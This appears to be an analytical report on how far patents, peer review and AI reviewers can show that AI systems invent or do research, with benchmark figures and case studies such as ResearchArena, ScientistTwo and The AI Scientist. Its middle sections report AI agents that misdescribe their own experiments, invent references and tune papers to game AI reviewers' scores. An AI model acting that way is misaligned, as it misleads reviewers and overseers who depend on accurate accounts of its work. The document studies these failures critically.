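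Hurried examiners are probably too lenient, rather than the others too strict. Examiners with less time made fewer objections for obviousness, which take the longest to prepare, and the patents they granted were generally less likely to be cited or renewed later.

Individual examiners' grant rates can differ far more than these averages. IP Author's *Prosecution Insights*, a commercial service for patent lawyers, lists one examiner who has granted 314 of 1,155 cases, or 27%, about 33 points below the average for the same division of the office. Economists use the assignment of examiners as a natural experiment. NYU Stern's *Faculty News* describes work that treats a start-up's first patent as a "lottery" won by drawing a lenient examiner.

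### Two offices and the courts

The European comparison also shows how much two competent offices agree about the same invention. Lemley and Sampat report the results for applications that both offices had finished processing.

| | Granted in the US | Not granted in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Granted by the EPO | 1,143 | 128 |
| Rejected by the EPO | 525 | 344 |

The two offices reached different results on 653 of the 2,140 applications, or 31%. If each had granted patents at random at its actual overall rate, they would have differed on about 45%, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

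Based on the table, an application from this group has a 59% chance of success at the EPO before the US result is known. That chance rises to 69% if the US grants a patent and falls to 27% if the US application fails. As with rediscovery tests, failure is more informative than success because success is so common.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than error. The laws differ, applicants may amend their claims differently in each place, and a company may drop an application in one market for business reasons. Lemley and Sampat are also reluctant to treat the EPO's decisions as the correct ones, since critics have accused the EPO of granting weak patents too.

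Courts examine patents much more carefully than patent examiners do, with two well-funded sides and often expert witnesses. In 1998 John Allison and Mark Lemley reported that US courts had found 46% of patents invalid in cases that reached a final ruling on validity. That rate can't be applied to all patents, because very few reach such a ruling, and the two sides tend to settle when the answer is clear, which leaves the courts with close cases. Still, it shows that when someone has enough at stake to search properly, they often find something the examiner missed.

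Examiners also reject some valid claims. The podcast *How well does patent screening work?*, which covers a later version of Matcham and Schankerman's study, reports that about a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim. An AI system's failure to get a patent is therefore weak evidence that it invented nothing.

### Can language models judge novelty?

If 19 hours is too short for a thorough search, an AI examiner might help, and it would also help check AI research outside the patent system. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI examiners on PatEx-Bench, a set of 1,000 US applications with the examiner's first decision on each. An agent gets the application as filed and can search about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, limited to those older than the application. It chooses which documents to open, then writes its own decision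 with reasons.

Claude Opus 5 was the best searcher of the 13 models tested. Its searches turned up 48.7% of the documents that the human examiners had cited, and it used 32.4% of them in its decisions. All the cited documents were in the collection, so a perfect search could have found every one. (A model can sometimes make the same objection from a different document, so not every miss is a mistake.)

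The models scored much higher on the decision itself, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, matched the examiner 87.6% of the time. But in the figures from 1996 to 2005, examiners rejected about 88% of the applications on which they made a first decision. On a set with that mix, a program that rejected everything would beat every model in the test. Qwen3.6-27B also used only 19.5% of the examiners' documents, so it often reached the right decision without the evidence to support it.

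An earlier benchmark from the same group, *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also covers later rounds. It tested mostly small or older models on 480 cases, and the best matched the examiner's decision 52.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 51.4% with no prior art and 50.0% with the documents from the examiner's file. The documents apparently had little effect on its decisions, which would be a serious flaw in a patent examiner.

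The models did better on the applicant's side. Another model judged that GPT-5-mini's replies to examiners answered 90.5% of the objections. An answered objection may still stand, but applicants who can produce competent replies for almost nothing have less reason to give up, and more of them could persist like the applicant above. Researchers have also built systems that draft whole applications, and the PatRe team expects these to add to examiners' load. The US office received 475,223 applications in 2025 and had 837,928 waiting for a first look. Nobody knows how many of them AI wrote, because applicants generally don't have to disclose it.

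### DABUS and the missing inventors

Even if every grant were correct, nobody could count AI inventions from patents, because the law requires a human inventor. Koza's 2005 controller patent, for example, names three people.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years trying to get an AI system legally recognized as an inventor. From 2018 he filed patent applications around the world for two inventions, a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both and said that no person had conceived them.

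In July 2021, South Africa granted Stephen Thaler the first patent to list an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The patent office checked that the paperwork was in order but didn't examine whether the invention was new or obvious, so the grant is not evidence that DABUS can invent.

Thaler did worse where the authorities examined inventorship. An Australian judge agreed with him in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. The EPO's appeal board, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, the UK Supreme Court and, in January 2025, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court all held that an inventor has to be a person. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. In June 2025 a Swiss court also refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but allowed the application to go ahead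 with Thaler named instead.

In these rulings, the courts were interpreting the word "inventor" in patent statutes. They did not need to find out how DABUS worked or how much Thaler had done, so the rulings did not settle whether AI can invent, though people sometimes cite them as if they had.

The US patent office issued new guidance on inventions made with AI in November 2025. It replaced 2024 guidance that set a special test for whether a person had contributed enough to such an invention. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and applies the same test to every invention. The inventor is the person who conceived it, which in US law means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

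This test works well when a chemist uses a model to screen candidates for a purpose the chemist had in mind. It is awkward when the complete idea first appears in the model's output. Read literally, the test then means that the invention has no inventor and so cannot be validly patented. An applicant in that position has a strong incentive to describe the person's part generously and the machine's part as routine assistance, and the patent office normally accepts the names on the form. The same company may want to tell investors that its AI made the discovery, so its press release could overstate the AI's role while its patent application understates it.

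Patent counts would be misleading even if applicants were frank, because one piece of inventive work can produce several patents. Crouch, in *The Third Way*, warns that his figures may count the same work more than once, since most applications belong to a family of related ones. Examiners are supposed to object when an applicant tries to patent the same invention twice, but IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025) reports that the US office's own reviewers found a possible missed objection in nearly 22% of the large-family applications they checked. A developer with 20 patents on its system's work may therefore have 20 inventions or only a few.

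### What the patent file can show

One advantage of a patent over a developer's own account of what its system can do is that someone who doesn't work for the developer has searched for prior art. Hegde, one of the researchers who followed the 2.15 million applications, says they found no evidence that the patent office "rubber stamps" them. Examination is a real check, and most AI companies' announcements haven't had one.

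However, examiners search patents much better than papers. In Lemley and Sampat's data, examiners supplied 43.6% of the citations to earlier patents but only 9.5% of those to other publications. Examiners' citations in PatEx-Bench are also mostly to patents, with 2,946 patents and 178 papers. This matters for language models because they are trained on a huge number of papers and, as Gupta and Pruthi found, can restate a published method in new words. An examiner may be least likely to find the source of an idea when it came from the academic literature.

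The second advantage is that a published application leaves a public record, which includes the filing date, a full description of the invention and the correspondence between the examiner and the applicant. Anyone can compare the filing date with the model's training cutoff, or repeat the prior-art search years later with better tools.

Someone assessing an AI invention can also use the file to separate the machine's idea from the attorney's. Knappich and colleagues compare a claim as filed with the same claim as granted, and treat the added text as a guide to what made the claim new. The assessor could make the same comparison, then look for the added features in the system's original output. The patent supports the conclusion that the machine found something new if the features appear there, but not if they first appear in a later letter from the attorney.

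This comparison doesn't require a grant. Suppose an examiner searched thoroughly and found nothing close to a machine's original claim, but the company then went bankrupt and abandoned the application. The record of that application would be better evidence of an AI invention than a patent won by adding a fifth step to the claim.

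## How reliable are human and AI reviewers?

Patent examiners don't judge whether an invention is important, and they rarely check that it works. Peer reviewers judge both the soundness and the importance of a paper, so an accepted paper could be better evidence of research ability than a patent. But experts often disagree about both, and two experiments at NeurIPS measured how often.

### Two committees for the same papers

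At NeurIPS, several reviewers score each paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the submissions to both. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, describe a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else had the same paper.

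| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

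If NeurIPS had rerun its reviewing with different people, about half of the papers it accepted would have been rejected. Rejections were much more consistent, largely because most papers are rejected.

Much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. In 2021 the area chairs marked which decisions could have gone the other way, and allowing for those marks lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But for 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject.

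A more selective conference would not have been more reliable. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". One set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. So if an AI-written paper won a spotlight, a second committee would be even less likely to repeat that decision than an ordinary acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They split each score into three parts:

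score = f + b + e

Here f is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. The earlier figure of about half for personal opinion comes from comparing e with f.

Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out much of e. Under this simple model, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was lower, at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper move closer together when they discuss it, and this agreement is counted as paper quality in the model.

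### Do scores predict citations?

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to check whether the 2014 reviewers had been right.

Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). The correlation was weak (0.22) among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that could be found. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The best predictor of citations for accepted papers was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers.

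Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. That is probably a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation nearly always shrinks when the range is narrow. Citations also measure popularity as much as quality. Still, a high score for an accepted AI paper is very weak evidence of whether other researchers will find it useful.

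### What an acceptance is worth

Yamada and colleagues turned the 2021 results into error rates. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted the other's disagreements as mistakes. On this reckoning, a NeurIPS committee accepts 17% of the papers it should reject and rejects 52% of the papers it should accept. (The 17% is higher than the 14.9% in the table because it leaves out papers that their authors withdrew.)

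Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers, 100 of which merit acceptance, and submits them all to such a committee.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merits acceptance | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Does not | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 201 | 799 | 1,000 |

The committee accepts about 20% of the papers, but only 48 of the 201 it accepts (24%) deserve acceptance. The share would be about half for human papers at NeurIPS, because a larger proportion of those deserve acceptance. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is good when the paper comes from a system that produces many bad ones.

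The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it attributes every disagreement to one committee's mistakes when both committees make them. If we assume instead that the two err equally often and independently, and that 26% of papers merit acceptance (about the share each committee accepted), the 2021 results imply that each committee accepts 12% of undeserving papers and rejects 32% of deserving ones. About 39% of the AI system's accepted papers would then merit acceptance, rather than 24%, but most of the acceptances would still be mistakes.

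The rates also depend on what kind of bad paper the system writes. An obviously poor paper has much less than a 17% chance of passing review, but a polished paper with a bug in its code could have a chance well above 17%, because the reviewers may never look at the code.

### How AI reviewers are built and tested

Few conferences would agree to review 1,000 machine-written papers, so developers often use a language model as the reviewer. Yamada and colleagues sent three papers to a workshop, but they also built an AI reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist.

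The reviewer is o4-mini, an OpenAI model prompted to read the paper along with the guidelines NeurIPS gives its reviewers, list strengths and weaknesses, score the paper and recommend a decision. It reviews each paper five times, then acts as area chair, reading all five reviews and making the final decision.

To validate the reviewer, the team compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its decisions on rejected papers too. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and a separate set from 2025, after its training cutoff. They report balanced accuracy, on which a coin toss scores 50%. It is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

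| | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, judged against another committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The AI reviewer performs on par with people on average, as Yamada and colleagues say, but it makes nearly the opposite errors on the 2025 papers. It accepts half of the bad papers, whereas the committee rejects half of the good ones. Of the 1,000 papers in the example above, the AI reviewer would accept 551, and only 83 of those (15%) would deserve acceptance.

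Its makers could reduce false acceptances by requiring a higher score, but this would increase false rejections. They acknowledge that the comparison with human reviewers is loose, because the papers came from different conferences. The drop from 69% to 66% after the cutoff is within the margin of error, so contamination probably had little effect on the result.

According to *XScientist* (2026), the first version of this reviewer, which used GPT-4o in 2024, reached 65% on 500 ICLR papers from 2022. The newer version was apparently not much better, though it was tested on different papers. *XScientist* also warns against ranking research systems by their published scores, since each team measured something different.

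The team used its reviewer to argue that The AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do. A reviewer that is too lenient can still detect such a trend if it is equally lenient with every model. However, newer models may also be better at writing in a style that AI reviewers score highly, and the scores alone can't show whether the research itself is better.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

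AI now also writes some of the reviews that people are supposed to write. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detection tool had labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. At least 8,015 papers, about two in five, had both a human and an AI-written review, so a paper may pass peer review at such a conference only partly on human judgment.

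Baumann and colleagues compared how well the human and AI scores predicted the final decision on those 8,015 papers. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between a person and a model. Papers had about four reviews each, mostly by people, so the human average usually drew on more opinions. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews they recognised as AI-written.

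Baumann and colleagues then had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers under controlled conditions. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with the human scores. The AI reviewers also asked the same questions about very different papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews.

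Five runs of one model give a steadier score than one run, but if the model misses a certain kind of flaw, it will probably miss it all five times.

ICLR allowed AI help in 2026 but required people to disclose it and held them responsible for the output. In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, the organisers said they would use detection tools to find suspicious papers and reviews, but would penalise people only after an area chair had found concrete evidence, such as invented references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

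ICML, a conference of similar standing, had some of its reviewers agree not to use AI at all and hid watermarks in the papers to detect violations. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML found violations in about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. AAAI, another AI conference, provided official AI reviews alongside the human ones. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors themselves and to dwell on minor issues. AI reviews can therefore be useful to authors and area chairs even if their scores are a poor basis for decisions.

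### How to raise a score without better research

Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily an author could raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, asked the model to rewrite the paper, and sent the new version back to an AI reviewer. They ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the score rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

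Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". Some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. None of the 0.45 increase came from better evidence, though not all of it is cheating, because better writing can deserve a slightly higher score.

People can also fool AI reviewers with papers that contain no research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run. The AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them, though this is the worst case in a deliberate attack, not a typical rate. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so anyone who looks only at the score would miss those concerns.

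### ResearchArena

An honest developer could have a similar problem if its system writes convincing papers about flawed experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested for this in a project called ResearchArena. They gave three general-purpose coding agents a subject, such as computer vision or operating system design, and a short guide to doing research. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent came up with an idea, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and revised its own work. The agents each made three attempts at 13 subjects, producing 117 papers in total for about $9 each.

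Zhang and colleagues sent the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a publicly available AI reviewer that scores papers on ICLR's scale. To interpret its scores, they also sent it 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The scores sometimes contradicted the written advice, so they read every review and recorded whether it favored acceptance, judging by the tone if the review didn't give a verdict.

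| Papers | Human score | Stanford reviewer's score | Stanford reviews favoring acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at ICLR | 6.54 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Rejected at ICLR | 5.02 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | – | 5.45 | 41% |
| Codex | – | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | – | 4.24 | 5% |

The gap in scores between accepted and rejected papers was 1.52 points for human reviewers and 0.25 for the Stanford reviewer. The AI's scores were slightly less spread out, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, an accepted paper outscores a rejected one about 91% of the time with human reviewers and about 60% with the AI.

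This comparison is unfair to the AI because ICLR used the human scores to make its decisions. A new committee would separate the two groups less sharply. If the correlation of 0.59 from NeurIPS 2021 applied here, the new committee's gap would be around 0.9 points, still more than three times the AI's.

Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission (5.42, after weighting for ICLR's acceptance rate), but they were worse than the rejected human papers when judged by the written advice. A developer could quote either result, and the scores make the papers look much better.

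Next, the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Some of this drop may be due to the change in reviewers, because the agents differed greatly in strictness. Codex gave the papers an average score of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.7.

The strongest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who checked each paper against its files. The project's web page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, gives the counts used for the first three rows below.

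| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or methods differ from the files | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Both results and methods differ | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support a conclusion | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The paper's headline mismatch rates of 31%, 5% and 77% count only papers where both the results and the methods were wrong. The figures in the top row also include papers with just one of these problems. By that count, 72 of the 117 papers did not accurately describe what the agent had done.

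Codex had the most accurate papers, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, and giving Codex faster hardware didn't help.

They did not check the files of any human papers, so we don't know how often people's papers have the same problems. Stronger models have also since replaced all three. But no reviewer who sees only the manuscript, however capable, can notice that a table disagrees with a log file. Liu and colleagues cite an audit in which an auditor detected flawed AI research with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the working files.

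### ScientistTwo's scores

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger system from Google. It takes the problem and code from a paper accepted at a leading conference and tries to beat the paper's results. It lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes changes, tests them on part of the data, and runs the promising ones in full. It then removes components one at a time to see which ones help, and writes a paper. This takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average.

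ScientistTwo improved on the published results for 86 of 107 problems (80%). The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion, because anyone can run the code and compare the numbers. Luck may explain some of the smaller gains, since the system tries many changes and keeps those that score higher. People also gave it a good question and a working method to start from, so its papers are best compared with the follow-up work that other researchers would have done.

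Before finishing a paper, the system sends it to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. If the score is below 8, the system plans and runs extra experiments to address the criticisms, revises the paper and resubmits it. Nam and colleagues therefore also report scores from the Stanford reviewer, which the system did not use. They give the results by round for 49 papers based on problems from ICML 2026 spotlights.

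| | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer acceptances | Stanford score | Stanford acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
| After one round of revision | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |
| Human ICML spotlights | 6.9 | 80% | 6.1 | 97% |

The first round of revision seems to have improved the papers, since the Stanford reviewer accepted 12 more of them. ScholarPeer's scores vary more than Stanford's, so it is fairer to measure the gains in standard deviations of each reviewer's scores for the initial drafts. ScholarPeer's average rose by about 0.8 standard deviations in the first round, and Stanford's by 0.4. In the second round, ScholarPeer's rose by another 0.3, while Stanford's fell slightly.

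The two reviewers also differ on how the final papers compare with human work. ScholarPeer scores them above the human spotlights, while the Stanford reviewer scores them below. From the ScholarPeer scores alone, the system's papers would appear to be better than some of the best papers at ICML.

Nam and colleagues also asked nine people to compare 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good and higher scores favour ScientistTwo, the average was 3.0. People slightly preferred the humans' methods (2.9) and ScientistTwo's choice of experiments (3.5). The test was small and covered only problems where the system had succeeded, but it is better evidence than either AI reviewer because the system had not practised on these people.

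### What is lost by tuning to the grader

We can think of an AI reviewer's score as Q + T, where Q is the quality of the research and T is everything else the reviewer rewards, such as confident wording or a large number of tables. If nobody has tuned a paper to the reviewer, a high score is some evidence of high Q. But a system that revises a paper until the score is high enough will raise whichever part is easier to raise. That will probably be T, because a rewrite costs 25 cents and better research can take days of computing. After enough rounds, the score mostly measures how well the system has learned to raise T.

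Using a different AI reviewer at the end helps only if its T differs from the first reviewer's. The correlations that Baumann and colleagues found suggest that AI reviewers share much of their taste, so tuning a system to one of them could raise its scores from the others without improving the research. The gap between ScholarPeer's scores and Stanford's shows only the part of T that they don't share. To detect the rest, people have to review the papers or someone has to check the work.

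Tuning is less of a problem when a system can pass a check only by fixing the fault. Nam and colleagues audited their papers by rerunning the code to see whether it gave the reported scores, looking for broken rules, checking that the references existed, and comparing the described method with the code. Without repair agents, all 50 papers passed the score check, but one had broken the rules, 19 of 1,840 references were false, and the code of 11 papers did not match the description. After they added agents to catch these faults, the remaining 49 papers passed all four checks.

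The system had again prepared for the test it would face, but the gains are mostly real, because replacing a reference that doesn't exist makes a paper better. The fix for the 11 mismatched papers is less satisfying, because the agent rewrote the descriptions to fit the code. This makes the papers accurate, but the methods in them may no longer be the ideas that the system set out to test. Even a perfect audit result can't rule out faults that the audit doesn't check for, such as a weak comparison or an unimportant question.

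Novelty is probably the quality most at risk. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that AI reviewers pay more attention to technical validity and less to novelty than human experts do. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select proposals that human raters found novel, but GPT-4o was not. A system that revises its papers to satisfy such a reviewer will add experiments and answer familiar objections, but it gains little by trying an unusual idea that might fail.

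Liu and colleagues use game theory to model what would happen if a whole field worked this way. They let x be the share of researchers who aim mainly for acceptance rather than exploring, and y the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of merit. The extra payoff is α + βy for aiming for acceptance and γ + κx for superficial reviewing.

Suppose α = −2 and β = 5. Researchers then do better by exploring until 40% of reviews are superficial, and by aiming for acceptance after that. With γ = −1 and κ = 2, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once half of the researchers aim for acceptance, because reading so many papers carefully takes too much effort. If both shares start low, they fall towards zero, but if both start above their thresholds, they rise until nearly all researchers aim for acceptance and nearly all reviews are superficial. Nobody then gains by changing strategy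 alone.

The model's numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so we can't use it to predict which way ICLR or NeurIPS is heading. AI-written reviews aren't necessarily superficial, either. But a conference on the wrong side of those thresholds could keep accepting a quarter of its submissions every year while an acceptance became weaker and weaker evidence that an AI system can do research.

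## What do accepted AI-written papers show?

In 2025, three companies announced that reviewers had approved papers written largely by their AI systems. Reviewers approved work by Sakana AI's The AI Scientist and Autoscience's Carl for workshops, and work by Intology's Zochi for the main programme of a leading conference. Zochi's result sounds the most impressive, but the three cases also differed in how much people contributed to the papers and how much the companies disclosed about failures.

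### How The AI Scientist wrote its papers

Yamada and colleagues chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects deep learning ideas that should have worked but didn't. They gave that theme to The AI Scientist, which went through four phases.

1. Ideas. The system wrote research proposals, each with a hypothesis, a list of experiments and possible weaknesses. It looked for similar work on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, so that it could drop proposals too close to existing papers.
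2. Experiments. The system got a simple version working, tuned the settings, ran the main experiments, and then removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Each attempt was a program that could run for up to an hour. If a program crashed, the system tried to fix it, and otherwise it tried to improve on the most promising version so far. The budget was 57 attempts, 21 of them for the first step.
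3. Writing. The system made the figures, wrote the paper, searched for references and revised the draft after automated checks.
4. Review. An AI reviewer scored the result.

Each paper took from a few hours up to the 15-hour limit. People had written the instructions for every phase, including some specific to this workshop. The writing prompt included the workshop's name, a note that it welcomed negative results, and advice on each section of the paper.

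### From 161 ideas to three submissions

The team had agreed with the organisers to submit three papers, and submitted nowhere else. The supplement gives how many ideas, experimental attempts and drafts people chose from.

| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
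| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

People filtered the output three times. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop and was realistic for current models, then whether the code ran and tested the hypothesis, and finally whether the draft had broken references, missing figures or the wrong length. For the pest paper, they also picked real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which the team submitted the three papers it thought were best, while also considering variety.

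The successful paper had by far the most drafts behind it. With only three papers, this could be a coincidence, but it's also what we'd expect if choosing among drafts helps.

Yamada and colleagues reply that nobody edited the papers, so without the filtering the system would have produced the same three, along with many worse ones and at a higher cost. This is a good defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review. But it doesn't show how often the system does so, and somebody still had to find the right draft among the 37.

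### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave the best of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions.

The team withdrew the paper after review. It had decided beforehand to do this whatever the result, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether to publish such work. The organisers therefore never made a final decision. They told the team they would very likely have accepted the paper, but Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it.

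The bar was also low, since the workshop accepted 70% of papers, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical workshop submissions would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance. Even if each had only a 30% chance, the figure would have been 66%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, thinks a mediocre graduate student could have done as well, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

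The paper is about making neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts, such as new arithmetic expressions made from known numbers and operations. The system added a training penalty for large changes between the network's representations of successive symbols. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made the network worse.

A negative result like this is useful if there was a good reason to expect the method to work. Sakana's researchers reviewed the paper and found no clear explanation of why the penalty should help, and the workshop's reviewers asked for one.

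The team also found problems that the reviewers had missed. The system had generated its training and test data at random without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. This overlap is a serious fault in a study of how networks cope with new expressions. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook rather than to the 1997 paper that introduced it.

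Even the description of the method was unclear. The penalty applied to the network's input representations, but the team thought readers might assume it applied to the network's internal state. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarising it. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts.

Yamada and colleagues judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Their judgment is better evidence of the system's ability than the reviewers' scores, because they had read the code and had no obvious reason to be harsh on their own system.

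### Carl and Zochi

Carl's record is weaker than its acceptance rate makes it look. According to Undark (2026), reviewers who didn't know who had written the papers accepted three of its four submissions, on which people had done varying amounts of work. Sakana AI adds that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection. The papers were still accepted because they were in a "tiny papers" track that aims to be inclusive. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025* (2025), the conference created this format for new researchers and those without the resources to write a full paper.

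Autoscience, a competitor of Sakana AI, has its own criticisms of The AI Scientist. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...*, reports the company's points that Carl's papers went through the final stage of review, that The AI Scientist's workshop specialised in negative results, and that three out of four is a better rate than one out of three. The first two points are fair, but the third means very little with so few papers. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and three in four with anything from 19% to 99%.

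An improved version of Carl later got a full-length paper into an ICLR workshop, and Autoscience says people edited only the citations and formatting. Buntz doesn't say how many of that version's papers were submitted. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, so it probably had many to choose from.

Zochi's paper faced much stricter selection. ACL (2025), the leading conference on language processing, received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for its main programme, or about 20%. Zochi's paper got a final score of 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2%. It was about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce things its developers trained it to refuse.

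In its announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology says the system passed peer review "independently". But it also says that people chose the subject, made the figures, fixed the formatting and small writing errors, checked all the results and code over several rounds, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. The replies matter because a good answer can persuade a reviewer to raise a score. The checks matter even more because similar checks could have caught the overlap in The AI Scientist's data. An earlier version of the paper had also been reviewed at an ICLR workshop.

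| System | Venue | Venue's acceptance rate | Submissions disclosed | Successful | Human work on the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | ICLR workshop | 70% | 3 | 1 | Choosing ideas, experiments and drafts |
| Carl, first papers | ICLR workshops, tiny papers | No figure | 4 | 3 | Related-work section, language, citations |
| Carl, later paper | ICLR workshop | Typically 60–70% | No figure | 1 | Citations, formatting |
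| Zochi | ACL main programme | 20% | 1 | 1 | Figures, formatting, checking, replies to reviewers |

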